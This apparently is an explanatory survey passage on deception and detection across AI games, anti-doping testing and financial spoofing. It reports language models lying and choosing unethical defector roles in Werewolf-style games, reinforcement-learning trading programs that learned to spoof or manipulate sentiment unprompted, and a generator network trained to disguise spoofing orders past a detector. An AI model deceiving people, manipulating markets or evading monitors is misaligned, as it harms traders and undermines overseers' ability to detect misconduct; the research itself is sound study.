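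In half of the games, the Jester could read notes on what had worked for earlier Jesters. With the notes, DeepSeek's win rate as the Jester rose from 30 to 70 per cent, and Llama's from 40 to 60. GPT-4.1's fell from 70 to 60, but in a larger set of games with randomly assigned names it rose from 63 to 93. Most of DeepSeek's notes were about imitating a werewolf, and some were also about making the imitation not look deliberate. With ten games in each condition, the size of any one change is very uncertain.

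By its own account, DeepSeek made things up in about 62 per cent of its deceptive statements as the Jester, while GPT-4.1 distorted the truth but never made anything up. Each model deceived in much the same way whatever its role.

### Does lying in a game reveal anything about lying elsewhere?

Bluffing at poker does not make a person dishonest. Scholars of games call the space in which players suspend ordinary social rules the "magic circle", and a language model that recognises a game may suspend them too. If an experimenter assigns it the role of a werewolf and asks it to win, its lies show obedience as much as dishonesty. The training data of language models also includes a great deal of writing about Werewolf and Diplomacy, so the models may be copying how people play.

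This is a strong objection to using such games to measure willingness to deceive, but a weaker one to using them to measure skill. A model that can keep up a false story for an hour under questioning has that skill, whatever led it to use it. These studies did not test how far the skill would carry over to a setting without fixed rounds, votes and a closed list of roles.

Olson and colleagues tried to answer the objection by letting models choose their role and by setting the same rules in ten different stories. One is a fantasy quest. In others, the players run a hospital, where defectors secretly favour certain patients, or a police force, where defectors abuse their authority. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage of times each chose to defect.

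| Model | Fantasy | Hospital | Policing | All ten stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 88 | 21 | 13 | 22 |
| Gemma3-27B | 15 | 64 | 88 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Claude and Qwen2.5 defected much more in the story that sounds most like a game, as the objection predicts. Nearly all of Claude's defections came from the fantasy story and from one about criminals that reverses the ethics of the two roles. Claude's results therefore give little support to Olson and colleagues' conclusion that all the models willingly take unethical roles. Gemini defected at about the same rate in every story. Gemma3-27B defected far more as a police officer than as an adventurer, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts.

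Even the hospital story has cards, points and a winner, so a model could still treat it as a game. Olson and colleagues also tested versions of the open models from which they had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. If the models treated defection only as a move in a game, this change should not have affected how often they defected. It had little effect on Qwen and Llama, but Gemma and DeepSeek defected substantially more often. This suggests that in Gemma and DeepSeek, the training that governs refusals outside the game also affects choices within it.

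## Doping control in sport: testing athletes who adapt to the test

Elite sport has officials who police doping, whereas a Diplomacy player who suspects a lie has no referee to appeal to. An athlete who enters a race under anti-doping rules presents herself as clean, so if she has doped, she misleads her rivals, the organisers and the public. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) publishes a list of prohibited substances and methods, and testers collect urine and blood to look for them.

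Under WADA's code, an athlete is responsible for any prohibited substance in her sample, whether or not she meant to take it. Perfidy, by contrast, requires an intention to betray trust. This strict liability makes doping violations much easier to prove, but it also catches some athletes who deceived nobody, such as those who took a contaminated supplement.

### How much testing deters doping

Economists study testing as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited checks faces someone who may break a rule. Suppose that doping gains an athlete g if nobody detects it and costs her p if somebody does, while staying clean is worth zero. If the chance of detection is d, doping is worth on average

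(1 − d)g − dp

This is zero or less when d is at least g/(g + p). With g = 1 and p = 4, a detection chance of at least one in five is enough to deter her.

A doping athlete's chance of being caught depends on how often she takes a test and on the test's sensitivity, which is the share of tested dopers it catches. If the sensitivity is 40 per cent, the tester has to test her half the time to have a 20 per cent chance of catching her, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

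Suppose each test costs the tester 1, each undetected doper does 25 worth of harm to the sport, and detection undoes the harm. If a fraction x of athletes dope and a test catches a doper with probability 0.4, each test prevents an average of 0.4 × 25 × x = 10x of harm, so it is worth its cost only if more than one athlete in ten dopes. As in poker, each side's payoffs determine the other side's frequency, so in equilibrium one athlete in ten dopes and the tester tests half of all athletes.

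### The penalty paradox

Suppose the sport now raises the penalty from 4 to 9. The threshold falls to 1/10, so the tester needs to test only a quarter of the athletes, which saves some money. But one athlete in ten still dopes because, as with false surrenders, the share of cheats depends on the other side's payoffs, and the harsher penalty doesn't change the tester's payoffs.

Tsebelis (1990) derived this result for criminals and the police, and Kirstein's *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring* (2009) applied it to sport. In the model, better or cheaper tests do reduce doping. Raising the test's sensitivity to 80 per cent would halve the doping rate to 5 per cent, and the tester would again need to test only a quarter of the athletes.

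By the same argument, a bigger prize for winning should lead to more testing rather than more doping. A little evidence supports this. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, a survey published in 2024, found that doping was no more common in the sports that the US anti-doping agency considers riskiest. Athletes in the highest risk group typically take the most tests and must name an hour each day when a tester can find them. The extra testing may have offset the extra temptation, although the agency could also have misjudged which sports are risky.

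The paradox depends on strong assumptions. Both sides know each other's payoffs and respond to them exactly, and the tester gains nothing from the size of the penalty itself. The tester also cannot make commitments in advance, and decides whether each test is worth its cost.

Suppose the inspector can make a binding promise to test every athlete slightly more than half the time. Athletes then do better by staying clean, so they all do, and testing costs him about 0.5 per athlete. Without the commitment, he was losing 2.5 per athlete in testing costs and harm. A harsher penalty also becomes useful, because with p = 9 he can deter everyone by testing just over a quarter of the time. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call an inspector who announces and commits to a strategy a leader.

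A promise to continue testing is hard to keep once every athlete is clean, because each test then looks like a waste of money and a tester who is free to cut back will do so. A sport can make the promise more credible by giving the testing to a separate body with a fixed budget and a minimum number of tests.

Commitment is less effective if athletes can tell when the tests have run out. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods and faces an opponent who can count the inspections. Suppose the tester has one perfect test for two periods, and an athlete wants to dope in one of them, with the same payoffs of 1 and −4. The tester's best plan is to use the test in the first period with probability 1/6 and otherwise save it for the second. If she dopes in the first period, her expected payoff is 5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 4 = 1/6. If she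 waits, she can dope safely in the second period if the test has been used, which happens with probability 1/6, so waiting is also worth 1/6. Without commitment, she sometimes dopes in the first period. If the tester commits to the plan, she stays clean while the test remains but dopes once she has seen him use it. Testers therefore have good reason to keep secret how many tests they have left.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people do not behave as the paradox requires. In Rauhut and Junker's (2009) *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, 196 people played a version of the game in which some could steal from one another and others could pay to inspect them. Stealing gained 5 points, and the fine was 6 points in one half of the session and 25 in the other. In equilibrium, the higher fine would cut inspections from 83 to 20 per cent and leave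 theft at 50 per cent. Both fell, but theft fell more. Inspectors cut back much less than predicted, so the higher fine deterred theft.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by simulating people who copy whoever is doing better. In a finite population, chance fluctuations eventually eliminate either crime or compliance, and a very high penalty makes crime more likely to disappear. But when inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, the size of the penalty again makes no difference. Sport may be closer to this case, since a few agencies test very many athletes, although agencies probably don't copy one another as the model assumes.

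### What a positive test means

A test also has a false-positive rate, the share of clean athletes it wrongly flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 athletes have doped, and that the test has a sensitivity of 40 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent. It catches 40 dopers and flags about 50 of the 9,900 clean athletes. Only about 45 per cent of the athletes it flags have therefore doped, even though it clears 99.5 per cent of clean athletes.

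How far an official can trust a positive test depends heavily on the base rate, the share of athletes who dope. If 20 per cent had doped, the same test would catch 800 dopers and flag 40 clean athletes, so 95 per cent of positive results would be correct.

Laboratories split each sample in two so they can check a positive result by testing the second half. This removes errors that are unlikely to happen twice, such as a mix-up in handling. It does not help an athlete whose body naturally produces an unusual result, because both halves will show it.

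False positives also make it impossible to deter every athlete if officials are free to interpret each result. In the second model in Kirstein (2014), *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Enforcement*, the test costs nothing but sometimes errs, and the official wants to punish only athletes who doped. If every athlete were clean, every positive result would be false, so the official would ignore positive results, and athletes could then dope safely. The model has three kinds of equilibrium. Athletes comply most often in the "lenient" one, where the official never punishes after a negative test and only sometimes after a positive one. Punishing some athletes who tested negative reduces compliance, because staying clean then offers less protection.

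WADA's strict liability rule is partly a way around this problem. Officials must act on a confirmed positive result even if they believe that most athletes are honest.

### From banned substances to blood profiles

The oldest kind of test looks for a prohibited substance or its traces, so it can find only what the laboratory knows to look for. In the early 2000s, athletes adapted to this limit by using a steroid that the standard tests did not detect, supplied by the Californian company BALCO. Testers learned about the steroid only when a coach sent them a used syringe in 2003, and a laboratory then developed a test for it.

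The Athlete Biological Passport looks for the effects of doping rather than the substances themselves. Cycling introduced it in 2008, and WADA then extended it to other sports. The passport tracks an athlete's blood over months and years and flags changes that are unusual for that athlete. *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* explains that a substance's effects on the blood can last longer than the substance itself, so testers have more time to find them.

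The passport's statistical model starts from what is normal for athletes in general and relies more on the athlete's own results as they accumulate. Suppose haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, averages 150 grams per litre across athletes. Individual averages vary around this with a standard deviation of 10, and each athlete's readings vary around her own average with a standard deviation of 5. A clean athlete's first reading should then have a 99 per cent chance of falling between about 121 and 179.

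If her first five readings average 140, Bayes's rule weights them 20 times as heavily as the population average, so the estimate of her personal average becomes 140.5. The 99 per cent range for her next reading narrows to about 126 to 155. A reading of 160 would be ordinary for athletes in general, but the passport would flag it as unusual for her.

The real passport also accounts for factors such as sex, age, sport and time at high altitude, and it combines several markers. *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables* gives the formula for one of these, the OFF-score, which is haemoglobin in grams per litre minus 60 times the square root of the percentage of young red cells. An athlete with 150 grams per litre and 1 per cent young cells scores 90. Some kinds of blood doping raise haemoglobin and cause the body to make fewer red cells. Both changes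 raise the score, so it can reveal a pattern that neither marker shows clearly on its own.

A flag means that a clean athlete would produce such a reading no more than one time in a hundred, which is different from a 99 per cent probability that the athlete has doped. If 1 per cent of athletes had doped and the passport detected 40 per cent of them, only 29 per cent of its flags would be correct. *Athlete biological passport*, a 2024 review, lists a probability of 99.8 per cent or more as "practically proved doping". That label is too strong unless the calculation includes how common doping is. After a flag, experts examine the whole profile, and only they can recommend a case against the athlete.

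The risk of a false flag also grows with the number of samples. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* defends an athlete whose passport contained 43 valid samples. Two of his haemoglobin readings fell outside his personal range, one after a legal blood donation, but none fell outside the normal range for the population. If each reading has a 1 per cent chance of a false flag, a clean athlete with 43 samples has a 35 per cent chance of at least one and a 7 per cent chance of at least two. Two of his readings for young red cells were also outside his range. The paper offers innocent explanations for all of these, but he could look for them after seeing the results, and the experts who reviewed the case evidently did not accept them.

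Athletes have reportedly responded to the passport by manipulating their blood less, so that their readings stay within their personal ranges. *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* lists this among the passport's weaknesses. But a smaller manipulation should also bring a smaller advantage, so the passport can make competition fairer even when it catches no one. Smaller manipulations are also easier to deter. If the gain falls from a quarter of the penalty to a sixteenth, the chance of detection needed to deter doping falls from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent.

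### Old samples and a corrupt laboratory

An athlete who knows today's tests can try to avoid them, but she can't know what tests laboratories will have in ten years. Sports bodies therefore keep samples and test them again later. The International Olympic Committee retested samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games, and more than a hundred athletes had their results annulled.

Suppose the original test catches 40 per cent of dopers and a later one catches 40 per cent of those who escaped. The combined sensitivity is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64 per cent, so the tester needs to test athletes only 31 per cent of the time to deter them, instead of half the time. This calculation overstates the benefit, because a penalty many years later deters less. By then the athlete may have retired and spent the prize money. The rival who should have won also receives the medal long after sponsors have lost interest.

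All these methods depend on honest laboratory staff. In Russia, officials made the laboratory part of the deception. Richard McLaren, a Canadian lawyer whom WADA appointed to investigate, reported in 2016 that the Moscow laboratory had declared positive samples negative on the sports ministry's instructions. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, laboratory staff and the security service replaced protected athletes' samples with clean ones. McLaren found that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had been involved or had benefited.

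The test's actual sensitivity for those athletes was zero, so no increase in testing or penalties would have deterred them. Keeping the samples would not have helped either if they contained clean urine. As with BALCO, insiders exposed the scheme. A runner and her husband, who had worked for the Russian anti-doping agency, spoke to German television in 2014, and the laboratory's former director spoke to the New York Times in 2016.

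*On Cheating and Whistleblowing* (Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher, 2004) adds informants to the inspection game by letting the controller ask the loser of a contest to blow the whistle on the winner. A loser has an obvious motive to make false accusations, but may also know things that laboratory tests don't reveal.

Even without a state conspiracy, a sport's organisers may not want to catch its stars. Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016) include organisers and customers in their version of the inspection game. If spectators and sponsors leave after every scandal, an organiser can lose more by exposing a doper than by leaving her alone. This lowers the value of detection to the organiser and raises the equilibrium doping rate. In the example above, halving that value from 25 to 12.5 would double the rate to 20 per cent.

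### How many athletes dope

Between 1 and 2 per cent of the samples that laboratories test each year are positive, but anonymous surveys suggest that far more athletes dope. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011. Their paper, *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), estimated that 43.6 per cent of athletes at the World Championships in Daegu, South Korea, and 57.1 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games in Doha had doped in the previous year. According to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, only 0.5 per cent of the tests at Daegu and 3.6 per cent of those at Doha were positive.

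If both figures for Daegu are right, the tests caught only about one in a hundred of the athletes who had doped in the past year. Many of them may have stopped doping long before the event, so the low detection rate is better evidence of the value of testing at championships than of the quality of the laboratory.

The survey protected athletes by ensuring that only they knew which of two questions they were answering. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell in the first ten days of a month, they answered whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, they answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past year.

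The researchers could still estimate the doping rate. Out of 900 athletes, about 300 should get the birthday question, and about 150 of them should answer yes. If 412 athletes answer yes in all, the other 262 or so should come from the 600 who got the doping question, which gives a doping rate of about 44 per cent.

Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues doubt these estimates in *Hidden figures* (2022). Many countries don't record births reliably, and people without a recorded date often use 1 January. An athlete who thinks of such a person gets the birthday question and answers yes. Suppose this applied to 180 of the 900 athletes. They would account for 180 yeses, and the birthday question would produce another 120 among the remaining 720 athletes. That would leave 112 yeses from the 480 athletes who got the doping question, or 23 per cent instead of 44. An athlete who wanted to avoid the doping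 question without lying could also choose someone with a suitable birthday.

Petróczi and colleagues also published results from a second survey at the same events, which listed four harmless statements about birthdays and one about doping, and asked athletes how many were true. The estimates were much lower, at 21.2 per cent for Daegu and 10.6 per cent for Doha. Researchers using passport blood samples estimated that 18 per cent of endurance athletes at Daegu had used blood doping. Most other surveys that disguise individual answers have produced estimates between 0 and 25 per cent.

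Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) reply in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* that the second method gave an implausibly low estimate of supplement use. It estimated that 8.6 per cent of athletes at Doha took vitamins and other supplements, while other studies put the figure for elite athletes at about 70 per cent. The first method gave 70.1 per cent. Ulrich and colleagues suspect that athletes lost count because the second method required them to add up the true statements in their heads. A model that allows for such miscounting fits the answers about as well overall and gives doping rates of at least 37 per cent at Daegu and 40 per cent at Doha.

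The answers to the supplement question are strong evidence against the low figure for Doha. They also limit how much unreliable birthdays could have distorted the high figure. If one athlete in five at Doha had thought of someone with a 1 January birthday, the true rate of supplement use would have been about 56 per cent, which is low compared with other studies, and the doping rate would still have been 40 per cent. Athletes at Daegu weren't asked about supplements, so the same check isn't possible there, and the true doping rate could be much closer to 20 per cent. After allowing for various kinds of wrong answer, Ulrich and colleagues treat 30 per cent at Daegu and 45 per cent at Doha as minimum estimates. All these estimates are far above the share of positive tests, but they are for 2011, and doping may have become more or less common since.

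### What athletes believe about their rivals

The inspection game models only the interaction between an athlete and the tester, but most of the gain from doping comes from beating other athletes. Economists often model rivals as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by doping whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither doped. An athlete's beliefs about her rivals therefore do not affect her choice in this model.

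If an athlete cares about fairness, her decision to dope can depend on whether she thinks her rival is doping. Suppose she values the improved chance of winning at 4, and the health risks and expected penalties at −3. Guilt about cheating a clean rival counts for another −2, but she would feel no guilt about a rival who dopes. Doping is then worth 4 − 3 − 2 = −1 against a clean rival and 4 − 3 = 1 against a doper, so she will dope if she thinks her rival is more likely than not to be doping. If her rival reasons in the same way, there is one equilibrium in which both stay clean and another in which both dope, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other.

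Testing can prevent doping by making it riskier for the athlete and by reassuring her that her rivals are clean. That reassurance depends on athletes seeing that others take tests, and a scandal like the Russian one can undo it even in countries with honest laboratories.

Athletes may well overestimate how much their rivals dope. Petróczi and colleagues describe a study of British club athletes that estimated doping at 3.9 per cent from reports about people the athletes *knew* to be doping, and at 21.4 per cent from reports about people they *suspected*. Some of the suspicions were presumably right, since dopers hide what they do. But an athlete who acts on suspicion may dope to keep up with rivals who are clean.

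High estimates of doping can also serve as advertising for contests that allow it. *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement* notes that promoters of the Enhanced Games, one such contest, suggested that a large share of athletes already dope in secret.

### The Enhanced Games

The first Enhanced Games took place in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026, with 42 athletes competing in swimming, sprinting and weightlifting. They could openly use substances approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The founder, Aron D'Souza, had promised that athletes would break world records at the event. First place paid $250,000, with a bonus of $1 million for beating a world record.

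Only one of the 22 events at the Enhanced Games produced a time or lift better than the official record (Bangor University, 2026). *Enhanced Games* (Muller, 2026) reports that the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds. Drugs are not the only possible explanation, because the event also allowed fast swimsuits that ordinary competitions ban (The Washington Times, 2026). Sports bodies do not recognise his time as a record.

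Front Office Sports (2026) reports that three athletes who said they were not using drugs won events against rivals who were using them. One was the American sprinter Fred Kerley, who had predicted that the 100 metres world record of 9.58 seconds would be broken. He won in 9.97, which would have put him last in the 2024 Olympic final.

These results show that lifting the ban and offering large prizes did not immediately produce a wave of records, but they are poor evidence of how well the drugs work. A world record is the best result from many thousands of athletes over many years, so 42 people on one evening would be unlikely to break many records even with substantial help. Some official records may also belong to athletes who doped without getting caught, so the comparison isn't simply between drugs and no drugs. A better test would compare the same athletes with and without drugs under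 the same conditions, including the same swimsuits.

The clean winners do not prove that drugs are useless either, since they may just have been better athletes. Their claims to be clean are also hard to interpret. Nobody at the event had to hide doping from the organisers, but an athlete who hoped to return to ordinary competition had good reason to say he was clean, whether or not he was.

The event is also weak evidence about what would happen if every sport dropped its ban. Athletes chose to enter, and those who objected to drugs could stay away or compete without them. If the Olympics allowed doping, a clean athlete would have to accept either the health risks of doping or a possible disadvantage at the most important event in her sport. Athletes would no longer need to deceive testers, but they would still face a prisoner's dilemma with their rivals.

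The money may attract more athletes than the drugs do. Hunter Armstrong, an American swimmer who competed in the Enhanced Games without drugs, says eight members of the national team have asked him how to enter the next one (Stewart 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games, Getting Paid*).

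## Spoofing in financial markets: false orders and the systems that detect them

Spoofing means placing an order to buy or sell while intending to cancel it before anyone trades with it. The spoofer hopes that other traders will see the order, misjudge supply or demand, and move the price in her favor. Spoofing is illegal, but a spoofer's order can look exactly like a legal one.

### The order book

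Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of the offers waiting for a match. If the highest offer to buy a share (the best bid) is $99.99 and the lowest offer to sell is $100.01, someone who bids $99.98 joins the list and waits. Traders can see how many shares people want to buy or sell at each price, and can cancel their own orders at any time.

The order book is informative because people with good news about a company tend to buy. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $99 or $101. The book shows more buying than selling 80 per cent of the time if the share is worth $101, but only 20 per cent of the time if it is worth $99. By Bayes's rule, a trader who sees more buying should put probability 0.8 on $101 and value the share at 0.8 × 101 + 0.2 × 99 = $100.60. If he sees more selling, he should value it at $99.40.

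Suppose a spoofer owns 1,000 shares and the order book shows more selling than buying. She places a very large buy order just below the best bid, so that sellers will trade with other people's orders before they reach hers. The book now shows more buying than selling, other traders' valuations rise from $99.40 to $100.60, and she can sell her shares for up to $1,200 more. She then cancels the false order, sometimes less than a second after placing it.

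Traders who know about spoofing will give the order book less weight. If spoofers make the book show more buying in half of all cases, regardless of the share's value, it will show more buying 90 per cent of the time for a $101 share and 60 per cent of the time for a $99 share. When traders see more buying, the probability that the share is worth $101 is then only 0.6, and they value it at $100.20. The spoofer therefore gains 80 cents a share instead of $1.20. Traders could protect themselves completely by ignoring the book, but they would also lose the real information in it.

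A false order is close to cheap talk, but anyone can trade with it while it stands, so the spoofer risks buying shares she doesn't want. A fast computer keeps this risk small.

### Simulated markets

In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) simulated markets to find out how many traders would keep using an order book that contained false orders. Each market had 28 or 65 traders and a single asset. The traders had only a rough idea of the asset's value and arrived at random times to bid for one unit or offer one for sale.

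Some traders, called zero-intelligence traders, ignored the order book and set a price by adding a random margin to their own estimate of the asset's value. Others used a method called heuristic belief learning, in which they estimated the chance that an order at each price would succeed by reading the book to see which recent orders had led to trades.

Suppose a trader who reads the order book values a unit at 102 and is choosing between bidding 99 and 100. He has seen 12 signs that a bid of 99 would succeed and 8 failed bids at that price or higher, so he estimates its chance of success at 12/20, or 60 per cent. For a bid of 100, he has seen 16 signs of success and 4 failures, which makes 80 per cent. His expected profit is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from the lower bid and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from the higher one, so he bids 99. A spoofer now bids for 200 units at 99. When nobody sells to her, he counts 200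 more failures, and his estimate for a bid of 99 drops to 12/220, or about 5 per cent. He therefore bids 100 instead, which starts to push the price up.

Like Crawford's believers, this trader treats every order as genuine. The simulated spoofer also had an unrealistic advantage, because it reacted instantly to every change and its false orders never traded.

In every market with traders who read the order book, prices rose after the spoofer arrived, and they rose more with 28 traders than with 65. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) likewise found that spoofing is much less profitable, and less harmful to others, in markets with high liquidity, where it is easy to trade without moving the price.

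When the other traders kept their old strategies, book readers in the smaller markets together lost an average of 184, while traders who ignored the book gained 19. The net loss of 165 was just under 1 per cent of what all possible trades would have been worth. Spoofing gained the spoofer only 4.3 in these markets, where buying one unit cheaply and selling it later earned 206.1 with spoofing and 201.8 without. A spoofer with more than one unit to sell could presumably gain much more.

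Wang and colleagues then looked for equilibria in which traders had adapted to the spoofer. The table gives the share of book readers in three of the markets with 65 traders. Markets with two figures had more than one equilibrium.

| Changes in the asset's value | Traders' own information | Book readers without spoofing | Book readers with spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Poor | 94% | 74% or 80% |
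| Medium | Medium | 56% | 52% |
| Large | Medium | 32% or 37% | 0% |

The share fell in most of the 18 kinds of market simulated, and clearly rose in only one. But reading the book usually remained worthwhile for many traders, so spoofers could still mislead them. Traders' total gains fell by about 1 per cent or less in most markets, but by about 5 per cent in the market in the last row, where everyone stopped reading the book. As with false surrenders, spoofing seems to do the most harm when it makes people stop using a useful signal.

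An exchange can make spoofing harder by hiding part of the order book. When Wang and colleagues hid the best price on each side in a market with medium changes in the asset's value and medium information, spoofing disappeared in three of the four equilibria they found. But hiding prices also takes information away from honest traders, and where the asset's value changed a lot, the harm to them outweighed the protection. Traders did better by reading the book but ignoring orders at the price level where false orders were most likely, which left them losing very little to the spoofer.

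### A manipulator that learns to look lawful

Exchanges and regulators also try to detect spoofing, and a spoofer can respond by making her orders look more like lawful ones. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) analysed this kind of contest in *Adversarial Classification*, with spam filters as their main example. In their model, the spammer makes the easiest changes that will get a message past the filter. The filter's designer predicts those changes and adjusts the filter in advance.

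Suppose a delivered message is worth 20 to the spammer, and each altered word reduces that value by 5 because it makes the advertisement less persuasive. If altering three words is enough to get past the filter, he loses 15 and still sends the message. If the adjusted filter forces him to alter five, he would lose 25, so he gives up. The filter can therefore miss some disguises and still deter him, as long as those disguises lose him more than the delivered message is worth.

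In 2020, Wang and Wellman's *Market Manipulation* applied this reasoning to spoofing. They simulated a spoofer and a market maker, a lawful trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell. One neural network, the detector, learned to tell their orders apart. A second, the generator, learned to alter the spoofer's orders so that the detector would classify them as the market maker's, with a penalty for changing them too much. The detector then trained on the altered orders as well, the generator learned to evade the new detector, and so on for three rounds.

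Wang and Wellman fed the rewritten orders back into the simulated market to measure their effects. The last row of the table is for a trader who made the same kind of trades as the spoofer but placed no false orders.

| Orders | Profit | Effect on price, compared with original spoofer | Caught by existing detector | Caught by retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofer | 411 | 100% | – | 100% |
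| First disguise | 362 | 50% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Second disguise | 310 | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Third disguise | 303 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| No spoofing | 324 | 0% | – | – |

Each disguise evaded the existing detector almost every time, but the retrained detector caught it every time. The first disguise also reduced the spoofer's advantage over the trader with no false orders from 87 to 38, and the second and third left her with no advantage.

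The reason seems to be that a false buy order works by making the order book look lopsided, while a market maker's orders are roughly balanced. Orders that look balanced to the detector also look balanced to other traders, so they mislead those traders less. An athlete who manipulates her blood less to stay within the limits of her biological passport faces a similar trade-off.

The generator was trained to imitate a market maker, not to maximise profit, so a manipulator who pursued profit directly might keep more of it. Wang and Wellman acknowledge that a cleverer disguise might do better. They also left out simulations in which spoofing barely moved the price, which makes the original spoofer look more successful than it usually was. The detector also had an advantage, because it was trained on thousands of labelled examples of spoofing and regulators have very few.

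### A rule about intentions

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made spoofing illegal in US futures and other derivatives markets. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...".

This rule bans a kind of lie, whatever its effect. A trader who places an order signals to others that she is willing to trade at that price, but a spoofer is not willing. Suppose the spoofer places her false buy order when the share in the earlier example is really worth $101. The order moves other traders' beliefs closer to the truth, so it isn't deceptive by Sobel's definition, but it is still illegal. Two former Deutsche Bank traders argued in a fraud case that their orders were not false because anyone could have traded against them while they were open. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2022.

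A cancelled order is very weak evidence that the trader always meant to cancel it. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that traders cancel 95 per cent of limit orders (orders with a stated price) on Nasdaq, typically in less than a second. Even spoofers who cancel all their false orders are only about 1.05 times (1/0.95) as likely as anyone else to cancel a given order. A market maker who cancels after bad news was willing to trade until the news arrived. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the rule against spoofing, says in guidance quoted by Byrd (2022) in *Learning Not to Spoof* that reckless trading is not spoofing.

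Some economists favor charging a fee for every cancelled order, which would require no proof of intent. But market makers would have to pay it too, and they might then place fewer orders.

Prosecutors look for evidence of what a trader planned. In 2015, a jury in Chicago convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial under the anti-spoofing rule. His computer programs placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. If anyone traded with even part of a large order, the programs cancelled the rest. The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act as decoys. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36 per cent of his small orders led to trades, compared with 0.08 per cent of his large ones.

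That gap is much better evidence than a high cancellation rate, because the same trader placed both kinds of order in the same market at the same time. The appeals court that upheld the conviction in 2017 distinguished orders a trader will cancel if conditions change from orders he never wants filled. Coscia received a three-year prison sentence.

Traders at JPMorgan placed their false orders by hand, so there was no program to examine. Investigators relied on order records, chat messages and former employees, one of whom pleaded guilty in 2018 and said he had learned the practice from senior colleagues. In 2020, the bank admitted to spoofing in the markets for precious metals and US government debt, and agreed to pay $920 million, which Byrd lists as a record. The CFTC, which resolved 16 spoofing cases that year, found that the bank's traders had placed hundreds of thousands of false orders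 over about eight years. It also faulted the bank's supervision, because managers had failed to stop the practice despite internal alerts and a complaint from a trader at the bank.

### Programs that learn to manipulate

Coscia told his programmer what he wanted, but a program that learns by trial and error can start spoofing without being told to. Byrd rewarded a trading program for profit in a simulated market, where ten of the roughly one thousand other traders used the order book to predict prices. The program learned to spoof because that was the most profitable strategy. Byrd had given it only a handful of actions and designed them to make spoofing possible, so spoofing was easier to learn than it would be in a real market.

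Byrd then trained a detector to recognise spoofing and used its score to reduce the program's reward. If a trade earned 100 and the detector's score was 0.9 out of 1, the trade counted as 10. The program learned to avoid spoofing and still made money, though less than it could have made by spoofing.

Programs can also learn to mislead with words. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) let a trading program set the tone of social media posts, which a language model then wrote. A second trader bought and sold according to the mood of the posts. Byrd gave the first program no goal except to maximise its reward and did not tell it what its actions meant. It learned to use the posts to influence the second trader, and its average daily profit rose from about $533 to $803. Profits varied so widely between trials that part of the increase may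 be luck. The second trader followed a fixed rule, so it could not learn to ignore the posts.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies manipulation through real trades. In its model, large trades move the price less per unit than small ones. If a trade moves the price by the square root of its size, for example, buying four units one at a time raises the price by 4, while selling all four at once lowers it by only 2. A learning program found ways to profit from this without being given the model, as long as prices were not too volatile.

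*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for governing AI in finance, concludes that spoofing by trading agents "arises often". Its evidence comes from programs that learned to trade in simulated markets, and language models with ordinary instructions may behave differently. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave two Claude models routine trading tasks in 1,680 simulated sessions, and none triggered a spoofing alert. There is little evidence from real markets either way, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) finds few studies of agents trading together in a live market. But Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) argue in *Spoofing and Manipulating* that conditions on Nasdaq would favour algorithms learning to manipulate the order book.

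### Whose intention counts

If a program starts spoofing on its own, it is unclear who, if anyone, had the intent the law requires. The question became practical in 2026, when the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents that can trade for them. Robinhood says customers are solely responsible for what their agents do, but Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, thinks regulators are unlikely to put all the blame on them. LexBlog expects disputes between the customer, the platform and the agent's developer. The CFTC has held firms responsible for their trading algorithms before, but it has not explained how a rule about intent applies to an agent that decides for itself when to place and cancel orders.

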